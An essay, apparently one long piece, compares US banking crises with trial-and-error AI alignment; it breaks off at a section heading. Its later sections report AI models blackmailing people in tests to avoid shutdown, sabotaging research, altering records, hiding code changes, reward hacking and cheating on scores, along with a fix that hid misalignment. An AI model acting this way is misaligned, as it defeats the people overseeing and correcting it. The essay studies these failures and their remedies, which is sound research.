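# Financial crises as an analogy for learning AI safety by trial and error

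## What the comparison between banking crises and AI safety claims

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Many of the people working on it expect to succeed by trial and error, as engineers usually do. In this approach, called iterative alignment, developers deploy or test a system, find where it fails, fix the failure and repeat with the next system. Banks and governments have learned in much the same way for more than a century. In a banking crisis, many banks fail, face runs or need public rescue at about the same time. Governments typically respond with new rules, but some years later there is another crisis. Some people see this history as grounds for thinking that developers can make AI safe by the same method, and others see it as grounds for doubting that, often based on the same few facts about 2008.

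### Iterative alignment and takeoff speed

*How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles that was online by March 2025, describes how OpenAI's view changed. The company once pictured artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as people across most intellectual work) arriving in one jump, from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. In that case, developers would have nothing comparable to practise on, and the best they could do would be to treat weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it at first declined to release its early language model GPT-2. The company now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and concludes that developers make the next one safe by learning from the one they have. It cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not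 definitive" for later ones.

Which picture is right depends on takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes the best-known dispute about this, between the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano's testable version of the slow view is that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the time, it was doubling about every 25 years. Yudkowsky compared the first transformative AI to the nuclear bomb, which had no slightly worse version to serve as a warning. He also pointed out that an AI with a reason to hide its abilities could understate them, so that even smooth progress would look sudden from outside.

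A slow takeoff leaves more chances to learn. Researchers can test AIs a little below human level, whereas in a fast takeoff they would have to finish their methods in advance, without experiments on anything similar. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a reconstruction of OpenAI's strategy by two outsiders who don't fully accept it, adds that each generation of models could help align the next. Governments also tend to regulate after they have seen a problem, so they need time between the first very powerful systems and AGI. On this view, a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. One commenter replied that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and no company can choose a slow one.

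More time helps only if it is long enough for complete learning cycles. A cycle begins with a failure, which must be detected, diagnosed and remedied, and ends when the remedy has been adopted and has faced its first real test. In a four-year takeoff, developers could complete about eight cycles of six months each, but not even one of ten years. A cycle can easily take that long when the remedy isn't tested until the next crisis.

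There is some evidence that cycles of trial and error in AI can be short. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how earlier models were willing to blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. His colleagues added training data to counter this kind of behaviour, and the measured rate fell to essentially zero from the model released in September 2025 onward. Leike also calls the present "easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce, and worries that automated AI research may leave little time for the harder version of the problem. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that safeguards that work on one model can fail on the next, so a developer who waits for visible harm will react too late.

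In a slow takeoff, change would also pass through the usual channels of competition, lobbying and government, with nobody in overall control. Banking is relevant because its regulators work under the same conditions. If takeoff is fast, there would be hardly any trial and error to judge, and the history of banking would be irrelevant.

### How a bank fails

A bank borrows from depositors, who can ask for their money back at any time, and lends to people who will repay over years. If a bank has made loans worth 100, with 92 supplied by depositors and 8 by its owners, the owners' 8 is the bank's capital. Capital is a source of funding, although "holding capital" sounds like keeping cash in a vault. When loans go bad, the bank still owes its depositors the full 92, so the loss comes out of capital first.

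| | Loans | Deposits | Capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| After a loss of 5 | 95 | 92 | 3 |
| After a loss of 10 | 90 | 92 | −2 |

A loss of 8 per cent on the loans costs the owners everything they put in. Beyond that point the bank owes more than it owns, which makes it insolvent. A capital requirement is a rule on how much of its assets a bank must fund with its owners' money. Owners have a reason to dislike it. If the loans gain 4, the owners are up 50 per cent on their 8, but if the loans lose 20, the owners lose only 8 and somebody else loses the other 12. Taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss is called moral hazard.

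Losses also spread from bank to bank. Suppose the bank that lost 5 has to bring its capital back up to 8 per cent of its assets and cannot find new investors. Its remaining capital of 3 will support only 37.5 of loans, so it has to sell the other 57.5 and repay depositors with the proceeds. If several banks do this at once, the price of loans drops, and banks that never made a bad loan take losses too.

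A run can make a bank fail even if none of its loans are bad. In a run, many creditors withdraw at once because each fears that the others will withdraw first. If the loans of the healthy bank in the earlier example are worth 100 to a patient owner but fetch only 85 in a quick sale, the bank has to sell loans worth about 54 to pay out 46, half its deposits. It loses just over 8 on the sale, which wipes out its capital. If all the depositors withdraw, the sale raises 85 against the 92 owed, and the last to withdraw lose 7 between them. So anyone who suspects that half the others will withdraw has good reason to go first, even knowing that the loans are sound.

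### Who has drawn the comparison

Most of the explicit comparisons date from 2026. The broadest comes from Paech and Cohen, in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy* (2026), a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Using case studies from the 2008 crisis and from the later growth of digital finance, they identify six difficulties that also face regulators of digital firms:

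- supervisors know less than the firms they supervise
- risk builds up across a whole system before anyone recognises it
- rules age faster than legislators can replace them
- late intervention leaves bad arrangements entrenched
- rules do not always achieve their purpose
- countries fail to coordinate

In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, a summary on an Oxford law blog, Paech calls the parallels between financial and digital regulation "structural, not cosmetic" and judges the digital case harder. After 2008, financial supervisors could at least agree that they wanted stability, while governments regulating AI and online platforms disagree about the goal itself. Paech still thinks the post-2008 reforms worked where governments funded them and provided new powers, data and skilled supervisors, and he wants spending on that scale again. The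 paper is only indirect evidence about alignment, since it deals with regulating digital firms in general. Because all of its cases come from finance, it also can't show which difficulties are peculiar to industries like banking and which arise wherever governments regulate something new.

*The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* (2026) claims that AI is repeating what happened in banking before the 2008 crisis, when known faults went uncorrected. It is a job advertisement from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for binding rules on AI. It begins in August 2005, when Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a gathering of central bankers that a decade of financial innovation had not made the world safer. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the premise "slightly Luddite". Three years later major banks collapsed.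 The post lists four such faults. Banks used their own statistical models to calibrate their capital requirements. Supervisors in a voluntary programme could examine the books but could not compel changes. The firms selling financial products paid the agencies that graded them. Lobbying had determined the regulatory perimeter, meaning which firms and activities the rules covered.

The post does not match each fault to a counterpart in AI, though the group's demands (evaluation that does not depend on companies' goodwill, disclosure required by law) suggest which counterparts it has in mind. The list of faults deserves more weight than the date in the title, because "2006" implies a crash about two years off and CeSIA offers nothing to support a timetable. Rajan is also famous partly because he turned out to be right, so a fair test would also count the financial warnings that came to nothing.

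In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) identifies two gaps that AI governance shares with bank regulation before 2008. Discovering a risk does not mean that anyone acts on it, and reviewing each model separately misses risks that build up across many companies at once. Mehta then designs bank-style safety buffers for AI companies. An article in Lawfare proposes copying the supervised self-regulation of the American securities industry.

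### Two readings of the same history

On the hopeful reading, society survived every banking crisis and came out of it with better rules. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) hope that an AI crisis could unblock international rules as the 2008 financial crisis did. That crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States, the Basel III standards on bank capital and a new international body, the Financial Stability Board. The paper attributes this response to specific conditions. The harm hit all the major economies, experts understood how it spread, suitable institutions already existed, and a few of them had the authority to move fast. COVID-19 had the scale and urgency but not those conditions, and it produced little durable international machinery.

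In a 2026 article on interest.co.nz, Mendonca and Baily cite a sharp fall in US bank failures after the reforms as proof that the new rules work, though they accept that none of the tools translates directly to AI. The fall is weaker evidence than it seems, because failures would have dropped from a crisis peak under almost any rules, and rules written in response to one crisis aren't really tested until the next.

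The pessimistic reading is that if finance learns poorly from its failures, AI should do worse, because finance is the easier case. Countries survive bank failures, and bank regulators have legal powers, long experience and a quantity they can measure. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a short version of this argument, which is that financial markets had extensive oversight and 2008 happened anyway. The Rajan episode is more troubling, because the knowledge existed and the people with the power to act did not use it. The pessimistic reading predicts poor learning even from failures that everyone survives, so it is separate from the argument that trial and error cannot work where the first serious failure is fatal.

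This kind of argument works only if banking is the easier case in every respect that matters, which is doubtful. Leike's team can put a model through an artificial emergency, with one AI as auditor and another judging the result, then change the training data and run it again. Nobody can rerun 2007 with higher capital requirements. A developer can also retrain its own model whenever it likes, while applying a lesson about banks usually means getting past legislatures and lobbyists. So we can probably learn a good deal from banking crises about whether governments will make AI companies act on what is already known, but much less about whether researchers can find technical fixes.

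The hopeful reading also has a weakness, because the financial system survived its crises for specific reasons. Mehta points out that when buffers fail in finance, central banks can inject large amounts of money into the system. Nothing equivalent exists for a misaligned AI that has spread.

### What the analogy needs

It is easy to find a comparison that gives the answer one wants. The Astral Codex Ten essay calls trading analogies back and forth "reference class tennis" and gives an extreme example, the argument that AI will be slow because it sits in a hard case like a turtle, and turtles are slow. AI does sit in a hard case, but the case has nothing to do with how fast software improves. Banking crises are evidence about AI safety only if whatever made their lessons last or fade is also present in AI.

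Contagion among banks can spread through hurried sales that push down prices for everyone. For AI, Mehta describes a single trick for getting round safeguards that works on several companies' models because they share designs, training data or tools. That shared weakness is a common cause of failure across firms. A bank run, however, depends on creditors racing each other for limited cash, which has no evident counterpart in AI. The balance sheet doesn't carry over either. A bank's assets must equal its liabilities plus its equity, as in 100 = 92 + 8, and an auditor can check this. Mehta concedes that AI capability obeys no such identity and that no market continually reprices an AI company's risk.

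The comparison may therefore hold for one mechanism and fail for another. Six tests follow:

1. Do lessons hold? It counts against trial and error if a weakness that one crisis exposed caused another later, and if AI developers' fixes likewise give way in new models.
2. Do the rules last? Bank regulation can be procyclical, loosening in booms and tightening after busts. AI rules would share that weakness if the same commercial and political pressures act on them.
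3. Does activity escape the rules? Regulatory arbitrage means changing the form or location of an activity so that a rule costs less while the risk stays.
4. Does learning keep pace? Credit cycles last years. Mehta puts AI capability cycles at weeks to quarters, which could mean faster feedback or simply less time to think.
5. Can society survive the failures, share the losses and halt the damage? Iterative alignment needs warning shots, AI failures serious enough to change behaviour or policy but not so serious that recovery is impossible. Banking also has resolution, the legal process by which an authority takes over a failing bank and closes, sells or restructures it.
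6. Which safeguards could AI borrow? A stress test, for example, estimates whether a bank would survive a specified bad scenario. It is worth copying only if someone can specify the scenario and measure the result for an AI system.

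## What each banking crisis taught and whether the lesson held

Five episodes in the United States between 1907 and 2008 illustrate trial and error in banking. After four of them, Congress passed major laws aimed at the weakness the crisis had exposed. In 1998, the trouble passed within months, and Congress went on to loosen the rules instead.

| Crisis | Weakness exposed | Remedy | Weakness left for the next crisis |
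| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1907 | The supply of banknotes could not grow in a panic, and there was no central bank to lend | The Federal Reserve, founded in 1913 | Depositors had no federal insurance, and many banks had little capital |
| 1930–33 | Uninsured depositors ran on weak banks | Federal deposit insurance and closer supervision | Insured depositors had no reason to avoid a reckless bank |
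| Savings and loan crisis, 1980s and early 1990s | Rising interest rates ruined mortgage lenders, and regulators let insolvent ones stay open | Higher capital requirements and a duty to close failing banks early | The rules relied on banks' own accounts and did not reach firms that borrowed outside the deposit system |
| 1998 | Investors with large debts all had to sell at once | A private rescue of one hedge fund and cuts in interest rates | Heavy borrowing, much of it short-term |
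| 2007–09 | Firms without insured deposits faced runs by their lenders | The Dodd-Frank Act and the Basel III capital standards | Deposits above the insurance limit could still run |

The panic of 1907 was mainly a shortage of cash, and *Hereafter* (Greve and Yue, 2017) explains how the law helped cause it. National banks could issue only notes backed by federal government bonds they had bought, so the supply of notes could not grow when demand rose. Banks also counted deposits at other banks as part of their own reserves. A country bank with deposits of 100 needed reserves of 15, but it could keep 9 of those in a city bank, which could in turn deposit half of its own reserves in New York or another financial centre. When runs began in New York in October 1907, banks across the country asked for their money back, and the New York banks stopped paying. *The Panic of 1907* (Tallman, 2012) treats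 the panic as a turning point because the campaign for an American central bank succeeded six years later.

The new Federal Reserve could supply currency, but it did not make the banks sounder. *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle* (Barr, 2025), a speech by a member of the Federal Reserve's board, describes the banks of the 1920s as short of capital and poorly diversified, partly because many states did not let them open branches. About 9,000 of the country's 23,000 banks failed in the Depression. Failure rates were lower in states with stricter rules, such as higher capital requirements. Congress responded with deposit insurance, closer oversight and a legal separation between ordinary banking and the securities business.

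Savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mainly for housing, failed for a different reason. Their mortgages paid a fixed rate for years, while their depositors could demand the current market rate. An association that earned 6 per cent on its mortgages and paid 10 per cent on its deposits lost money every day it stayed open. Congress and the regulators let these associations make riskier loans with less capital, hoping they would grow enough to recover. Insured depositors had no reason to leave, so even an insolvent association could keep borrowing and taking risks. By 1989 fewer than 3,000 associations remained, and more than 500 of those were insolvent on their own books. Barr puts the final cost of the clean-up at $160 billion, roughly 5 per cent of a year's GDP.

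In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and investors who had borrowed to buy risky bonds had to sell whatever they could. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that began the year with about $5 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, lost 44 per cent of its capital in a month. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for fourteen banks to put in about $3.6 billion. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) notes that the US Treasury secretary called the 1998 crisis the worst in fifty years, and that the 2008 crisis followed much the same course, with unexpected losses leading to forced sales and then to a withdrawal of credit.

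By 2008 ordinary savers rarely ran on banks, and most runs came from professional lenders. Investment banks had no insured deposits and borrowed for short periods. If their lenders refused to renew the loans, they were in much the same position as an uninsured bank in 1907. Federal Reserve History's *The Panic of 1907* draws this parallel. In 1907 depositors ran on New York's trust companies, which did not belong to the group of banks that lent to each other in emergencies. The 2008 crisis centred on investment banks, which had no direct access to the Federal Reserve.

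Some of the lessons held. A shortage of banknotes has never again brought down the American banking system. But banks still repeatedly end up with too little capital and with creditors who can withdraw their money at short notice.

### Banks that were hurt in 1998

A sequence like this is easy to construct in hindsight, because no reform covers everything and a historian can always find the gap that allowed the next crisis. A better test is whether the banks that suffered in one crisis did better in the next.

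If banks learn from bad experiences, those that suffered most in 1998 should have done relatively well in 2008. Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested this on 347 American banks and similar firms that existed in both 1998 and 2006. They compared how far each firm's share price fell between 3 August 1998 and its lowest point that year with the return on its shares from July 2007 to December 2008. The average fall in 1998 was 26 per cent, and the average loss in the later period was 31 per cent a year.

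Banks that did worse in 1998 also did worse in the later crisis. Each percentage point lost in 1998 was associated with a further loss of 0.66 percentage points a year in the later crisis. By the end of 2009, 26 of the firms had failed, or 7.5 per cent of the sample. A bank whose 1998 return was one standard deviation lower (about 12.5 percentage points) was 5 percentage points more likely to fail, which is a large effect relative to the overall failure rate of 7.5 per cent.

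The pattern does not seem to come from the same people repeating their mistakes. Lehman Brothers did have the same chief executive in both crises. The *New York Times* quoted him in March 2008 as saying "We learned a ton in '98", and Lehman went bankrupt that September. But only 43 per cent of the banks had kept their chief executive from 1998 to 2006, and Fahlenbrach and colleagues found no significant difference between those banks and the rest. They also found that the pattern appeared only in crises. Returns over a similar stretch of 1997 did not predict losses in 2008, and losses in 1998 did not predict returns in 2005 and 2006.

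Fifty-one banks were in the worst third in both crises. Before each crisis they had grown faster than the others and had about 30 per cent more leverage, meaning more assets for each dollar of their owners' money. In 2006, short-term borrowing made up 18 per cent of their liabilities, compared with 8.5 per cent at the other banks. These traits explain only part of the link between the two crises.

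The result counts against the idea that a bad experience makes a bank safer, but it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If performance in the two crises had been unrelated, about 39 banks would still have landed in the worst third both times by chance. More than half of the roughly 116 worst performers in 1998 were not in the worst third in 2008. The effect appeared only in the larger half of the sample, banks with assets above roughly $2 billion. The study also ranks banks against each other, so it would have missed the improvement if every bank had become equally more careful after 1998.

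The finding has two other possible explanations. Some banks may have moved into assets that looked safer but were not, which Fahlenbrach and colleagues say they cannot rule out. Others may have understood the risk and kept it because shareholders gained more in the good years than they lost in the occasional disaster. That would be a failure of incentives, which more experience would not correct.

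### The reforms of the early 1990s

Even if individual banks don't learn from crises, governments can. The savings and loan crisis and a simultaneous wave of ordinary bank failures led to two reforms that later events could test. An international agreement called Basel I raised capital requirements. A 1991 law introduced "prompt corrective action", which requires supervisors to restrict a bank as its capital falls and to take it over within 90 days once its capital drops to 2 per cent of assets. Supervisors had often let insolvent banks stay open in the 1980s, and Congress believed the delay had increased the losses.

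*A Comparison of Small Bank Failures and FDIC Losses* (Balla, Mazur and colleagues, 2017) compares the failures of 1986 to 1992 with those of 2007 to 2013. The FDIC (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) insures deposits. The paper concentrates on small banks, which governments do not usually rescue, to limit how much bailouts distort the comparison.

| | 1986–92 | 2007–13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial banks at the start | 14,260 | 7,320 |
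| Failures | 1,085 (7.6%) | 416 (5.7%) |
| Average capital of failed banks in the quarter before failure, as a share of assets | −2.0% | 1.4% |
| Insurer's average loss on a failed bank, as a share of its assets net of book equity | 21.0% | 26.3% |

Bank failures fell in the later crisis even though unemployment peaked at 10 per cent, against 7.8 per cent in the recession of 1990–91, and small banks had moved heavily into commercial property and construction loans, which are among the riskiest they make. Balla and colleagues estimated how banks' characteristics and local economic conditions affected failure in each period. They then used the 1980s estimates to predict how the banks of 2006 would have fared in the milder conditions of 1986 to 1992. The predicted failure rate was only 3.6 per cent, while the actual rate in their sample was about 6.2 per cent. The main reason for the difference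 was capital, which had risen by 2.2 per cent of assets.

When the same exercise uses the relationships of the later period, it implies that the banks of 1985, which had less capital but also less property lending, would have had a failure rate of 2.7 per cent in 2007 to 2013, against an actual 4.7 per cent. So it is not certain that small banks as a whole had become safer. In both versions, the severity of the recession mattered a great deal and capital helped. Governments also gave banks more general support after 2007, which may have prevented some small banks from failing.

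The rise in the insurer's losses is harder to explain, because supervisors followed the 1991 law and closed banks while the books still showed some capital. But in a crisis a failed bank's assets are typically worth only 75 to 85 per cent of their stated value, so the books overstated the banks' capital. A bank with stated assets of 100 and capital of 1.4 owes 98.6. If the assets fetch 80, the shortfall is 18.6. Under the old practice the supervisor would have waited until capital reached −2, when the bank owed 102, and the shortfall would have been 22. Closing the bank earlier saves 3.4, much less than the 20 by which the books overstated its assets.

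This explains why early closure saved so little, but not why losses went up. Balla and colleagues could not consistently attribute the increase to property lending or to the worse economy. One clue they found is that, in both crises, banks with a lot of uncollected interest on their books were more likely to fail and cost the insurer more when they did. A bank has some discretion over when to stop counting unpaid interest on an overdue loan as income, so a bank in trouble could make the number that the law used to trigger early closure look better.

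The total cost of bank failures depends on the number of failures as well as the loss from each. If higher capital prevented some failures, the reforms may have reduced the total cost even as each remaining failure became more expensive. Balla and colleagues think this saving was sizeable, although they can't estimate it with their model.

### Evidence that banks do learn

Several studies give more reason for hope than the comparison of 1998 and 2008. In *Does a Bank's History Affect Its Risk-Taking?*, Bouwman and Malmendier (2015) used American banks' regulatory reports from 1984 to 2010 and found that banks that had survived a shortage of capital tended to hold more capital and take less risk afterwards. The difference was still visible 10 to 25 years later.

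This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings of Fahlenbrach and colleagues. A fall in the share price is milder than running short of capital, and the typical bank's shares rose by 12 per cent in the six months after their 1998 low. Perhaps the 1998 crisis did not hurt banks enough, or for long enough. Selection is also a problem, because a bank that nearly failed and changed nothing is less likely to be around 25 years later, so the survivors would look cautious even if few banks had learned.

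Banks that had watched other banks fail tended to hold less capital and take more risk, according to Bouwman and Malmendier. Kim and Miner (2007) offer part of an explanation in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*. Banks improved their own chances of survival more when other banks had nearly failed than when they had failed outright, and they learned more from local cases than from distant ones. One plausible reason is that other banks can see and copy what a surviving bank did to recover, but can assume that a closed bank was badly run.

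A bank's own narrow escapes can mislead it too. Kim, Kim and Miner (2009), in *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience*, followed 2,696 American banks founded between 1984 and 1998, 259 of which failed. They counted a recovery whenever a bank's financial rating stayed in the danger zone for at least two quarters and then climbed out, and they gave older recoveries less weight. The risk of failure rose with recovery experience up to a threshold, then fell as that experience increased further. The threshold was lower for banks that had also had very good periods to compare with the bad ones.

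Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to faulty inference. Managers whose bank has recovered once credit whatever they did at the time and repeat it in a situation where it does not fit. This is plausible, but the study did not observe what managers concluded. The higher risk may also partly reflect banks that had not fully recovered and relapsed, because the study gives recent recoveries the most weight. The benefit beyond the threshold is also limited. By the published coefficients, a bank with no very good periods remained at higher risk than one that had never been in distress, at every level of recovery experience in the sample.

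Greve and Yue found that bankers' experience of the panic of 1893 still influenced them in the panic of 1907. In 1907, banks in some towns lent to each other, while banks in others printed substitute money, more than $250 million of it nationwide, which worked only if local shops and employers would accept it. The choice depended partly on what had happened in 1893. Where depositors had run on the banks, bankers were less inclined to ask the public for trust and preferred to rely on each other. Where bankers had headed off a looming run, they were more willing to turn to the public. Bankers had clearly remembered something about how to get through a panic, but the rules on banknotes and reserves that made panics likely were the same in 1907 as in 1893.

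People may retain the lessons of a crisis better than firms do. Yu (2017), in *Is This Time Different?*, traced where 301 bank chief executives had worked during the savings and loan crisis. Those who had worked in states with more bank failures later ran safer banks between 1999 and 2009, with fewer bad loans and more assets they could sell quickly. However, their banks did not borrow less or grow more slowly than others, and heavy borrowing and fast growth were two of the traits of the banks hurt in both 1998 and 2008. Yu also acknowledges that boards that already wanted caution may have picked cautious people.

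*CEOs' Prior Professional Experiences and Bank Risk*, a study of 658 chief executives between 1992 and 2022, found that banks held more capital when their leaders had earlier worked for a bank in distress. The effect was stronger when the experience was recent. This is encouraging because it suggests that people learn from failures they lived through, but banks lose that experience when those people retire.

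### Why a few crises teach so little

It is hard to tell whether a reform worked, partly because banking crises are rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a crisis in any year, and a reform halves it. The probability of ten years without a crisis is 78 per cent if the reform works and 60 per cent if it is useless. A decade without a crisis is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the reform works. Raising that ratio to 10 would take nearly ninety years without a crisis.

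Each crisis also differs from the others, so its lesson may concern a danger that won't return in the same form. In the figures from Balla and colleagues, small banks with more home loans were less likely to fail between 1986 and 1992, which fitted a long-standing belief among bankers and supervisors that lending on houses was safe. That belief was a poor guide to the crisis of 2007, which began with home loans, though small banks had mostly avoided the worst of them.

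During the property boom of the 2000s, Kim and colleagues interviewed a West Coast bank manager who said his colleagues were "much better equipped to deal with a similar crisis" because they had lived through the property collapse of the early 1990s. He did not expect a serious crisis even if the market crashed. The researchers quote him as an example of what banks gain from experiencing both good and bad times, but with hindsight his remarks look just as much like overconfidence.

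A lesson can also do harm when a whole industry adopts it. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study businesses can benefit from failure* reports Anne Miner's argument that firms that copy the same best practice become more alike, and so more vulnerable as a group when conditions change.

Lessons about fragility in general should apply to more crises than lessons about one cause. "Do not fund long fixed-rate mortgages with short-term deposits" helps only against a rise in interest rates, whereas more capital helps against losses of any kind. Correia, Luck and Verner (2024), in *Failing Banks*, assembled data on most American commercial banks from 1865 to 2023 and found the same signs before failures throughout the period: losses rise, capital shrinks and the bank comes to depend on expensive borrowing. Anyone with the published accounts could have predicted many of these failures, including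 those from before deposit insurance.

In banking, the general lessons have held less well than the narrow ones. A narrow remedy, such as a currency that can expand in a panic, removes one problem and costs banks little in normal times. A general remedy, such as more capital, costs bank owners money every year, and in most years nothing happens to show that it was worth it. A handful of crises also cannot settle how much capital is enough.

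The same distinction applies to iterative alignment. Training a model not to blackmail people is a narrow remedy. Judging whether the model has become less dangerous in situations nobody has thought to test is more like deciding how much capital a bank needs.

### Deposit insurance

One remedy, deposit insurance, has lasted and has mostly done what its designers intended. In the earlier example of a run, the last depositors to withdraw lost 7 between them, so everyone had a reason to go first. If the government promises to cover that loss, depositors gain nothing by hurrying. The promise protects only depositors, not the bank's other creditors, but it works whatever has gone wrong with the bank's loans, so it does not depend on predicting the cause of the next crisis.

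Banking became much calmer after 1933. Bank failures with runs were common before deposit insurance, according to the updated version of *Failing Banks*, which extends the data to 2024. Barr describes a long period of quiescence afterwards, but he credits the reforms of the 1930s as a package, so the calm can't be attributed to insurance alone. Better evidence for insurance comes from years when many banks failed. More than 1,600 banks failed between 1980 and 1994 without causing a general run by insured savers, and insured depositors lost nothing in any of the failures that Balla and colleagues studied from both crises.

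Those failures also help explain why this lesson held. Each bank failure tests deposit insurance, so it has been tested many hundreds of times, not only during crises. It also doesn't depend on bankers remembering past crises, and even savers who have never heard of 1933 stay calm because they know they will be paid.

Deposit insurance stopped most runs by small savers, but it did not stop banks from failing. Correia and colleagues find that even when runs were common, bank failures could usually be predicted from weak accounts, which suggests that many of the banks that depositors ran on were already in poor health. Preventing runs also removed a crude form of discipline on banks, and the savings and loan crisis showed how expensive moral hazard could become when supervisors did not replace that discipline. Insurance also covers deposits only up to a limit, which Congress raised from $100,000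 to $250,000 per depositor during the 2008 crisis. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, most of its deposits were above that limit, and its customers ran much as uninsured depositors had in 1907.

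## How well AI developers have learned from failures so far

Banks have held on to narrow lessons better than general ones. We can test whether AI developers do better by looking at cases where a developer found a failure, fixed it and then checked the model in situations the fix did not cover. Few such cases come with published numbers. Most of those that do are Anthropic's studies of its own models, so the evidence comes mainly from a developer assessing its own work.

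### The blackmail fix

The best-documented case is the one Jan Leike described, in which Claude models blackmailed people in tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) explains how Anthropic dealt with it. The tests are honeypots, each of which gives the AI a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime.

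The researchers concluded that this behaviour came from a gap in the safety training, not from any part of the training rewarding it by accident. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations, while the honeypots had the model work as an agent, using tools and acting on its own. Where the safety training gave no guidance, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from the internet, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

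The researchers tried several versions of the obvious remedy, which was to train the model on cases like the test. They compared these with a less obvious remedy, which was to train it on cases where a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The tokens in the table are the word fragments that models read.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
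| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing the bait in similar cases | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusing and explaining why | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice, which looked nothing like the honeypots, worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled them. It also gave the best result on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in audits the researchers had kept separate from training.

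This changes the meaning of the near-zero blackmail rate that Leike dates from September 2025. The model released that month, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was one of two that Anthropic had trained on honeypots. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about two months later with the broader training. For those two months, the blackmail figure made the problem look closer to solved than it was. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of fix risky because it removes the evidence of misalignment without removing much of the misalignment.

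The broader training is the best evidence that a general lesson can hold. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not target blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later training. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model starting with Opus 4.5, which was released about six months after the Claude 4 models that had shown the problem.

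Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a finite list of situations and that they ran most of the experiments on smaller models. They also do not expect these methods to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A later study on Anthropic's alignment blog describes progress on the original blackmail tests, but also new scenarios in which AI agents misbehaved in other ways, by altering records, hiding a change to some code or mislabelling a transcript.

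### Ten failures that researchers can measure

AI agents can now go through part of the learning cycle much faster than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training, and each team had up to two days. A separate program scored the results on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

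The agents never saw the test questions and did not know about one further benchmark. On that hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents scored roughly 150 methods for a single failure. Bankers get far less practice, since the American banking system had only five major crises in a century. The agents' methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, but the researchers each had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure was also the best of many noisy scores, so it probably overstates their performance.

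When the agents in the study worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. They needed several different measures of the same failure before the model's behaviour really changed. This result matters for trial and error in general.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Hopes that each generation of AI will help align the next depend on results like this one, but this was an easy case because the two models were so close in ability.

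Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so little can be inferred from the low count about what agents that tried harder could do.

A larger limitation is that this can't start until somebody has noticed a failure and built a benchmark for it. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Similarly, a regulator with a perfect benchmark for the savings and loan crisis would still have missed the runs of 2008. Other AI failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each attempt would take far longer than half an hour.

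### When a fix hides the failure

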